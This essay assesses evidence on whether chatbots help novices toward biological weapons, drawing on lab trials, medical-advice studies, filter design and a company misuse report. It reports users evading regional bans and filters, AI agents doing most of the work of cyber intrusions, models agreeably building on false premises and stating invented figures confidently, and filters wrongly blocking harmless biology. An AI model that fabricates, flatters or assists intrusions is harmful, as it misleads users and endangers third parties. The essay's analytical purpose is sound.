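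The trial was imprecise because the tasks were harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without chatbots and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the lower rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Forecasters were also too optimistic about the novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the novices would succeed without chatbots and 27% with them. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

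Oddly, virologists, who know how much skill their work takes, expected nearly a third of untrained people to succeed with the internet alone. Only 17 virologists gave estimates, but the result is a good reason not to rely on experts' intuition, whether they are worried or relaxed, about how much a lack of practical skill protects us.

METR (2026), an AI evaluation non-profit that employs one of the trial's senior authors, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems right, because chatbots helped much less than most people had predicted. But a large reduction would be hard to justify based on nine successes.

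### Further along, but seldom finished

The chatbot group did better on most of the smaller measures. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with chatbots and 55% without them. That difference narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the result would look weaker if the researchers had tested for harm as well as benefit.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, 80% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. However, counting only the people who kept coming can make the two groups less comparable than they were when randomly assigned. The chatbot group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts.

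To measure partial progress, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the chatbot group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the earlier steps of a task to reach the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In a statistical model that accounted for this, the probability that chatbots helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

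The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model to estimate the effect of chatbots on a typical task of this kind. The estimated success rate with chatbots was about 1.4 times the rate without them, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The researchers chose this analysis after they saw how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they registered in advance. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit that may not be real.

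In the same model, novices with a chatbot were an estimated 1.3 times as likely to complete all three tasks as those without one, again with an interval that includes no effect. That is well below the near tripling that comes from multiplying together a factor of 1.4 for each task.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. This suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. The ratings don't show that people in the chatbot group would have been better off without AI, because they could divide credit among several chatbots and used chatbots more often than any one website.

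Between the second and eighth weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without chatbots became more convinced that it would have helped.

METR suggests that the trial may underestimate what people could do with the same models in real life, because many participants were slow to learn how to use them. For example, 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped a chatbot work out what had gone wrong. More practice might well have helped, but the trial provides little direct evidence of that. People who used the chatbots more or uploaded more pictures did no better at cell culture.

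### Bad plans and clumsy hands

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested for researchers at SecureBio and RAND whether a lack of practical skill, the natural first explanation, accounted for the low success rates. They looked at the core task of assembling DNA, the only one of the five in which the chatbot group did worse. It required some decisions on a computer before any practical work, and a chatbot should be good at helping with those.

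Of the 77 people with chatbots, 60 started the task by asking for materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly because their requests included the right items, but many had also asked for wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right items in their final attempts. Only 29 of those also used a method that could work, and 12 people succeeded.

| | Original count | Count from notebooks |
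|---|---|---|
| Started the task | 60 | 60 |
| Had a workable plan | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a workable plan | 21% | 41% |
| Failed with an unworkable plan | 4 | 31 |
| Failed despite a workable plan | 44 | 17 |

In the original count, 44 of the 48 people who started and failed had a workable plan, so practical work seemed to be the problem in 92% of cases. In the count from the notebooks, only 17 (35%) had a workable plan, so most of the failures on this task involved a plan that could never have worked.

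More than half of the people with a workable plan still failed, so practical skill remained an obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the success rate for the practical work. The people who got the plan right may have been the most able, and some of the others would have failed at the practical stage even with a perfect plan.

By a rough calculation, correct advice might at best have doubled the number of people who finished the task. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. The gain for all three core tasks together could have been smaller, because people would still have had to produce the virus, which few managed.

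These counts cover only the chatbot group, so they don't show how often people without chatbots made the same mistakes. But 18% of the internet-only group succeeded at this task, slightly more than in the chatbot group. Perhaps some people trusted a chatbot's wrong answer when they would otherwise have looked up the right one.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found in 2025 models. The newer models are also much better at handling badly worded questions, which novices tend to ask. The researchers conclude that a trial with newer models could show more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it rests on comparing the models' advice, and nobody has yet published a trial in which novices followed the newer advice in a laboratory.

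Newer models have other weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found that leading AI agents could interpret past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice usually can't supply the hint that an expert could.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial had the opposite problem with the difficulty of its task. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone attempted the same routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

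On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A final chemical test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had the right product.

This last result isn't evidence that ChatGPT helped. Five successes can't be split evenly between two groups of equal size, so one group had to come out ahead, and by chance it would be the ChatGPT group half the time. The researchers say the trial was too small for statistically significant results. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word the next question to the chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how novices would do without expert help.

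Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much. They would prefer one that almost nobody can complete without AI. Almost nobody could complete Active Site's earlier task, with or without AI.

The researchers' observations are more useful than their totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Because the advice often failed on particular pieces of equipment, the researchers suggest a new kind of safeguard in which a model could refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory machines. Such refusals would also make the model less useful to students.

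### What held back earlier weapons programmes

The historical case that practical skill is a barrier comes largely from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the American and Soviet programmes with smaller, secret ones run by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up mostly by working alongside people who already have it. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* also covers her argument that a programme that hires good scientists can still fail if it is badly run or if secrecy stops them from learning from one another.

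Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at West Point, the cult had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited scientists from among Japan's best students. Yet its anthrax attack killed nobody. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* puts the cult's wealth at about $1 billion and presents it as a case study of people who had money and specialists but lacked practical skill.

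Some of Aum's failure may have come from a gap in textbook knowledge. By one account, its lead biologist, who had trained as a virologist, didn't appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. A chatbot could explain that difference in seconds. If the account is right, historians may have blamed poor practical skill for some failures that began with a wrong idea, as the first analysis did with Active Site's novices.

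*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes another obstacle. Someone who can complete each stage of a weapons project separately still has to make the stages work together and keep the whole operation running. The article therefore recommends disrupting how would-be attackers acquire expertise and combine the stages, instead of regulating each new technology by default.

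Active Site's trial didn't test this kind of integration. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and kept the tasks separate, so participants never had to carry one project from start to finish. The nine people who completed the core tasks were therefore further from being able to build a virus unaided than their success might suggest.

The historical evidence is also limited, because all of these programmes came before chatbots and the big state programmes were meant to produce dependable weapons in quantity. Someone trying to start an epidemic might not need an arsenal, because a contagious agent spreads by itself. Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are strong evidence that building a weapons programme is hard, but weaker evidence that a small group could never cause an outbreak.

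### How quickly people learn

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that it is a mistake to rely on tacit knowledge for protection, because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. By their estimates, a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably or to recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Working out the cause of an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

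They agree that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills, which huge numbers of people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some still at school, take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in biological engineering.

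These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and colleagues, which a lone attacker would lack. The scientists estimated how long each skill takes from their own experience, which totals about 60 years of laboratory work. Nelly Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis of Active Site's trial, so the two publications are not independent.

Active Site's trial is a fairly good test of the estimates, because its participants had eight weeks and no supervision. More than half of those who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Jia and colleagues therefore seem to be right on this point.

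But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with a virus that is relatively simple to produce. Many people learned basic skills quickly, but most of them still didn't finish in the time available. A determined attacker could spend more time.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the simplest route to mass harm needs only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a public demonstration would show attackers which route to take. Jia and colleagues may know more than they can safely publish, but readers then have to accept a crucial step in the argument on trust.

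In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further and say that models are "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". The trial is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this claim, because 73 of 77 people with guidance from the best models of mid-2025 failed to complete a set of tasks much easier than making a weapon. The result fits better with a weaker version, in which the user is unusually able, has more time or already has some training. Either way, Brent and McKelvey's call for tests that follow the structure of a whole task is sensible, and the mistakes Rodriguez and colleagues found in the notebooks show why such tests are needed.

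### The next trial

METR counted four new frontier models launched during Active Site's trial. It recommends running such trials about every six months and using them to check whether quicker tests on a computer still predict what people can do.

Finding people who can run a trial like this well is harder than finding the money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for the written questions of LAB-Bench. METR also wants trials with trained scientists.

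Active Site is running or has recently finished a second trial of novices. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research-training programme, offers future fellows "a rich dataset from a new 2026 novice uplift study". No results had appeared by early December 2026. One proposed project would combine the new data with earlier studies to estimate how the same people would have done with a different model. If that worked, researchers could learn something about each new release without running another two-month laboratory trial.

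After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with chatbots to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That would be about five people in a group of 77, one more than in 2025, and no trial of this size could distinguish such an improvement from luck. METR gives a 15-percentage-point benefit as an example of a result that would make the policy implications clearer. With that benefit, about 17 people in the chatbot group would succeed if the internet-only group did as well as before.

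A smaller improvement could still show up earlier in the work. If the 2026 models have stopped making the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found, many more than 29 of 77 people should reach the practical stage of the DNA task with a workable plan, even if few of them finish.

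## How consumer AI tools fail

Chatbots give wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones. Wrong answers endanger patients who follow them, but they protect the public when the user is planning an attack, because the attack is more likely to fail. When a safeguard misses a dangerous request, the user gets what they wanted and other people bear the risk. Wrong answers to would-be attackers are therefore a good reason to doubt warnings about mass casualties, while safeguard failures support those warnings. The best-documented failures, in health advice, are mostly irrelevant to them.

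### Confident error

The specialists who tested Anthropic's 2026 models without safeguards complained more about poor judgement than about missing knowledge. In April, they most consistently criticised Mythos Preview for its tendency to favour complex, over-engineered approaches over simpler, more practical ones. One evaluator told Anthropic that the model had suggested technical solutions "which would actually guarantee failure". The model also presented speculative predictions as confidently as well-established steps.

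Mythos Preview was also too agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. When a user started from a false assumption, the model tended to build on it instead of challenging it. Graders who read the biologists' plans for an imaginary catastrophe independently noticed that some participants had proposed ideas that could never work, and the model had simply developed them.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, released in June, often detected a scientific flaw in a request and then carried out the request anyway. It presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or made them up. Testers could tell these apart only by working out the figures themselves, and users who can do that need the model much less.

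In September, testers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also reassured users that real obstacles were not a problem, but readily revised the plan when challenged. The system card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes, still describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only superficially relevant.

There has been some progress. Scientists on an Anthropic fellowship said Mythos 5.1 pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. Anthropic also thinks some of these faults may be worse in the version its testers used, which had no safeguards, than in the one customers get.

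Errors like these count against the claim that a chatbot can let a novice cause mass casualties today, because one confident mistake can ruin an attempt. They are weaker evidence about trained people. Most of the specialists could work with Mythos Preview towards a plan they judged to have only narrow gaps, though closing them still took a lot of expertise that the model didn't supply.

### The person who needs help can't check it

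Ouagrham-Gormley warns that people who need a model's help won't know when it is wrong, which fits what Anthropic saw with Mythos 5.1. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

Medicine provides better evidence of this problem than biosecurity does, because researchers can safely run large trials. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of a medical problem and randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than people without them.

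In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, so about 26 of the missing 60 percentage points were lost because the right answer never came up. One reason is that users left out necessary information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message contained only part of it.

The other 34 points were lost when the chatbot mentioned a correct condition but the user didn't choose it. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

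Experts are better at catching an AI system's errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, or details the AI had invented. Cardiologists supervising the system caught most of these, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. The system also corrected itself when a cardiologist asked about a hallucination, but a user has to suspect an error before asking about it.

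A more cautious tone might not help novices much. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a small study in urban India, people who read transcripts of medical chatbots took concise, directive language as a sign of competence. They found a chatbot less credible when it offered them options. If people elsewhere react the same way, users may trust a chatbot less if it is trained to express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

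The comparison with biological weapons is loose. Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models, and their participants had little at stake. An attacker could spend weeks on the problem. Laboratory work also gives some feedback, since a failed experiment shows that something went wrong, even if a novice can't tell what.

### Why this protection shrinks

As models improve, they make fewer errors for a novice to miss. Suppose a project has ten steps, the model gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and the user notices and fixes a share *c* of the errors. The chance of ending up with a faultless plan is then:

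P = (1 − e(1 − c))¹⁰

With invented figures, in which a novice catches 10% of errors and an expert catches 80%, the formula gives:

| Model's error rate per step | Novice's chance of a faultless plan | Expert's chance of a faultless plan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 66% |
| 5% | 63% | 90% |
| 1% | 91% | 98% |

With the worst model, the expert is nearly five times as likely as the novice to end up with a faultless plan. With the best, their chances are almost equal, although the novice has become no better at spotting mistakes. A better model's remaining errors may be subtler, but this makes surprisingly little difference. A novice using a model with a 5% error rate would still have a 60% chance of a faultless plan even if they caught none of its errors.

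This formula is as rough as the estimate for flawless virus protocols, but it shows why a novice's inability to check the answers is only a temporary protection.

The evidence on whether the protection is already shrinking is mixed. In Anthropic's June exercise on protecting a crop, two pairs led by general microbiologists beat every pair led by a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better. But graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist pair beat one of the specialist pairs on every measure.

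The specialists seem to have kept their small advantage by noticing technical details, including a trade-off missing from the model's output. Five pairs are again too few to support firm conclusions, and the generalists were trained biologists, so their success is weak evidence of how novices would do.

Anthropic's testers reported similar errors of judgement in April, June, September and November, which suggests that models' judgement is improving more slowly than their knowledge. Mowshowitz expects somebody will eventually overcome these weaknesses, and isn't convinced that Anthropic's methods would detect the change in advance. Chatbots' mistakes are therefore reassuring only if tests show that each new model still makes them.

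### What safeguards do

Refusals, filters and account bans work at different points. A refusal comes from the model, while a filter is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that checks what the user asks and what the model writes. A ban usually comes after the model has answered some of the user's questions.

Companies use other safeguards alongside filters. In its February risk report, Anthropic lists manual vetting of customers who want an exemption from the filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security to prevent theft of the model's files.

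Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a filter trained on examples based on the company's rules for which content to allow and which to block. When the filter detects a blocked topic, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology. The filter can fail by blocking something harmless (a false positive) or by letting through something it should have blocked (a false negative).

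Some mistaken refusals happen because a filter misclassifies the topic, and better training can reduce them. Fable 5's first filter blocked almost all biology, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) quotes a joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" even after Anthropic loosened the filter.

Other errors arise because the filter has the text of a request but no information about its purpose, as with Narayanan and Kapoor's persuasive email. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If a chemist and a poisoner ask the same question about the venom, a filter that has only the question must block both or help both, however well the company trains it. Vetting users helps because it gives the company some information about who is asking.

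Dangerous requests are rare, so even a very accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people ask a chatbot ten million biology questions a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would block 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones.

Cutting the wrongful blocks by 85%, about the size of Anthropic's reduction in August, would leave 15,000. If the looser filter missed five dangerous questions a day instead of one, the value of the change would depend on how much harm the extra four could do. Anthropic says it checked that its new filter still generally blocks harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't include the rate at which the filter misses them.

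People have bypassed safeguards on consumer products, and they can use open-weight models without any. These failures support claims of catastrophic risk only to the extent that the model could really help an attacker. Blocking harmless requests makes safeguards more of a burden on users, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous a model is.

### Bad health advice

Several research groups have tested chatbots' medical advice since mid-2025, and all found a substantial rate of dangerous answers. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes a physician-led evaluation of 888 answers to patients' questions. Claude gave unsafe answers 5% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. In *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (2026), Houston reports a test in which a fifth of the answers from five popular chatbots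 were "highly problematic".

Physicians and scientists at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco led a newer test of chatbots on 100 clinical cases. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the advice could have caused severe harm 8.9% of the time with GPT 5.5, the best model, and 24.5% with Llama 4 Maverick, the worst. These rates are higher than the 2025 ones, but the two tests used different cases and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that chatbots have got worse.

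OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined 960 of its responses to written cases. The product recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In some cases describing a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

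The product's advice on borderline cases was also easily swayed. The odds that it would change were 11.7 times as high when the description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The 95% interval is wide, from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the lower end is a large effect. This tendency resembles the agreeableness that the biologists complained about in Mythos Preview.

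At least one person has come to serious harm after taking a chatbot's advice. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to give up chloride and had read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. After three months of eating sodium bromide, he arrived in hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he stayed for three weeks. His bromide level was more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026 and none repeated the mistake, though their answers were incomplete.

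Even low error rates matter because so many people use these tools. According to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite, one in six American adults, or more than 40 million people, asks a chatbot for health information at least once a month. If each asked one question a month and 1% of the answers were unsafe, chatbots would give more than 400,000 unsafe answers a month. Many would do no harm, because people ignore advice or check it with a doctor.

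Most of this research doesn't show what people would have done without a chatbot, which is the same weakness Peppin and colleagues found in the classroom exercise about pandemics. Bean and colleagues compared people with and without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how often they chose the right level of care. Both groups usually chose wrong. So the evidence that chatbots often give bad medical advice is strong, but the evidence that they make people's decisions about care worse is much weaker.

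Klaus and MacCarthy contrast this "real and significant threat to public health" with the debate about AI destroying humanity. The threat to patients deserves attention, but it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. A chatbot could misjudge a medical emergency and still save a trained virologist weeks of work. The medical studies are relevant to biological risk mainly because they show that untrained people struggle to use the information a model can provide. This is a reason to doubt the claim about novices.

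### Vulnerable users and fraud

ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct people who describe suicidal thoughts to crisis support. Researchers who tested it found that these messages appeared unpredictably, and less often when a patient described a specific method, which clinicians generally treat as a sign of greater danger.

The test showed that a safeguard can fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. Because the test used written cases, it doesn't show how many real users have been harmed. This failure is a reason to ask for test results before relying on a company's biology filters, but it isn't evidence that those filters fail in the same way.

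Fraud and biological attacks both harm people other than the chatbot's user, but a chatbot's mistakes do much less to protect victims of fraud. A fraudster can send thousands of messages and needs only a few people to believe them, so one clumsy message makes almost no difference. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may lose months of work because of a single wrong answer. A chatbot can therefore be very useful to email fraudsters long before it is much use to anyone attempting a biological attack.

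## What documented misuse shows

The best public evidence of people using a chatbot for worrying biological research concerns working scientists, and the company that reported them doesn't claim they meant harm. The evidence about hacking is much stronger, because criminals and spies have already used AI to carry out most of the steps in real attacks. Several bombers and knife attackers have also consulted chatbots, though it is seldom clear that the answers made a difference. There is no publicly known case of a chatbot helping someone carry out a biological attack that caused mass casualties, but chatbots are so new that this proves very little.

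### Five research projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, runs to 154 pages and covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The biology part describes five cases, which concerned:

1. chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry
2. bird flu
3. orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox
4. animal venoms, with new painkillers as one stated goal
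5. toxins, as part of a national research programme

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, saying that identifying them could expose them to harm. "We do not assert that they intended harm," it wrote. It was worried because the research could also serve a weapons programme, and because the users had hidden their locations to get round its ban on their regions. The chikungunya work was planned for a military research institute. The scientist working on toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

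The amount of help varied a lot. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged the help "primarily clerical". That understates the help, which included study design, but neither model could do biology at an expert's level.

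In the orthopoxvirus case, the much stronger Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. That could save a scientist weeks of writing, though this writing all comes before any laboratory work. The filters also let through most of the venom and toxin research. Anthropic had designed them to keep known weapons that could cause a catastrophe away from novices, and this was new research by professionals.

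All five cases involved trained people, at least two of whom seem to have had access to suitable laboratories. The cases therefore fit Moulange's worry about states and skilled people better than the claim about novices.

The cases Anthropic published were the most notable misuse it had found, and it says they aren't typical. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It didn't say how many of the rest were worrying. To its knowledge, no other company had published evidence of this kind, so nobody outside the industry can tell whether Claude's users are unusual. Company records also wouldn't include people who run open-weight models at home.

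Anthropic argues that the most capable wrongdoers will look innocent, and may even believe they are. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science. But if openly sinister requests are suspicious and a clever weapons programme would send innocent-looking ones, only evidence from outside the conversation can clear a scientist.

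### From working scientists to weapons plots

Many news reports expressed more certainty than Anthropic did. The full headline of Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) described the actors as "plotting virus experiments". Campbell's Engadget article, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (2026), gave the impression that the weapon was an established fact. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went furthest. Its first sentence stated that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not reported.

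Other accounts got the facts right but chose loaded words. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, began with "several potential plots" and explained in the next paragraph that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate. A plot requires intent to harm, which Anthropic declined to assert. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* also reported, further down, that the company wasn't alleging that intent. The Associated Press was more careful. Its headline, in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, referred to misuse "that could have supported biological weapons".

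McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, made two subtler mistakes. It described all 35 or so research efforts as having "potentially concerning activity", when most were ordinary science. It also put Anthropic's line that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which was about hacking, between two passages about biology. The next quotation mentions cybersecurity, but a hurried reader would probably still conclude that amateurs can now make biological weapons.

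Anthropic deserves some of the blame. It filed the five cases under "biological misuse" in a report that repeatedly uses the term "threat actors", and a reporter could understandably assume that a threat actor is someone who intends harm.

### What specialists made of the cases

Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, read the report before its release. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, and he wants companies to offer such abilities only to trusted researchers. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also read it early and saw evidence in it that bad actors were trying to use AI covertly to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

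Both went beyond what Anthropic claimed to know. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder that the pathogens already circulate and cause disease in various parts of the world, so studying them is "not suspicious on its own". Work at a military institute doesn't imply a weapons programme either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that threaten its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to such a programme, Koblentz would want to see the scientist's publications, the institution's ties, the funding, and other evidence that the country had a programme at all. In his view, the published cases don't allow anyone to make that judgement.

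The specialists disagree largely about how to interpret the scientists' secrecy. Koblentz accepts that it can be a sign of a weapons programme, but it can also mean that scientists in a country where the tools are blocked want the same tools as everyone else. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity went a little further, telling Gounder that the cases were "compatible with legitimate researchers" getting round the regional blocks.

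Hiding one's location is weak evidence of weapons work if many legitimate researchers do it too. Suppose that 1,000 virologists work in countries where Claude isn't available and that ten of them belong to a weapons programme. All ten hide their location to use Claude, and so do 30% of the other 990, who just want a better research assistant. Anthropic would then find 307 virologists hiding their location. About 3% of them would work on weapons, compared with 1% of all the virologists, and the rest would be ordinary scientists. If only 1% of the legitimate researchers hid their location, the figure would be about 50%. Nobody has published the real proportions.

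The published evidence supports Koblentz's reading better than Weber's. Weber is right that some governments probably have weapons programmes, and he may know things about them that he can't share. But Anthropic didn't name the countries in these cases, so an outsider can't link the cases to those programmes.

The cases do establish that scientists with links to states of concern want American frontier models and often manage to use them. Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case in May, and the operator of the service behind them was back within days. The service also tried another company's model for requests Claude wouldn't answer. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which model it was or whether it answered. One company's safeguards can therefore slow a determined group, as they did with bird flu, without keeping it away from AI.

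Tom Inglesby's point holds under either reading. He credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but noted that it did both voluntarily. No US policy requires anyone to assess frontier models for national security risks in biology. If Anthropic had chosen not to look for the attempts or not to disclose them, the public would not know about them.

### Why hacking looks so different

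In the same report, Anthropic describes hackers who used AI for far more than advice. AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations the report covers. People chose the targets and reviewed the results, while AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke in and copied data.

In one intrusion, criminals took login credentials belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did "nearly all of the work". A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic believes campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

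These cases have victims and stolen files, so they are better evidence of harm than any test score. They are weaker evidence of how much the AI helped, because the company estimates this from the speed, scale and depth of an operation and has no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI.

Not all the hackers were beginners. They included suspected Russian spies and associates of an established extortion gang. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company. AI seems to have helped competent individuals do the work of a team more than it turned novices into experts.

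An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack without a laboratory, because it can write the attack program and run it itself. The chatbots in the Active Site trial, by contrast, could only advise people who were doing the work themselves.

Retrying also takes far less time and effort on a computer than in a laboratory. A program fails in seconds, often with an error message that explains why, and the agent can fix it and try again all night. One group in the report attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating an approach that had worked once. An AI that fails at most attempts could therefore be a formidable hacker and still be nearly useless for laboratory work. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 95% over 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but only 3% for a laboratory team with time for three.

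The report's cases of conventional weapons development fit this explanation. Volz counts three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. They mostly involved software, which is the part of a drone or missile that a language model can produce by itself.

The hacking cases are a good reason to expect AI to speed up the parts of biology done on a computer, as it did with the grant application. They are much weaker evidence about how AI would affect the physical work.

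### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

In 2025, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, considered the threat from generative AI "purely theoretical" without further evidence of its use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI 'purely theoretical'*. But by December, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) had listed five cases from that year in which extremists used AI while planning an attack: two bombings in the United States, a school stabbing in Finland, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers and a foiled plot in Singapore. DW also reports that extremists were moving from using AI mostly for propaganda towards using it for planning.

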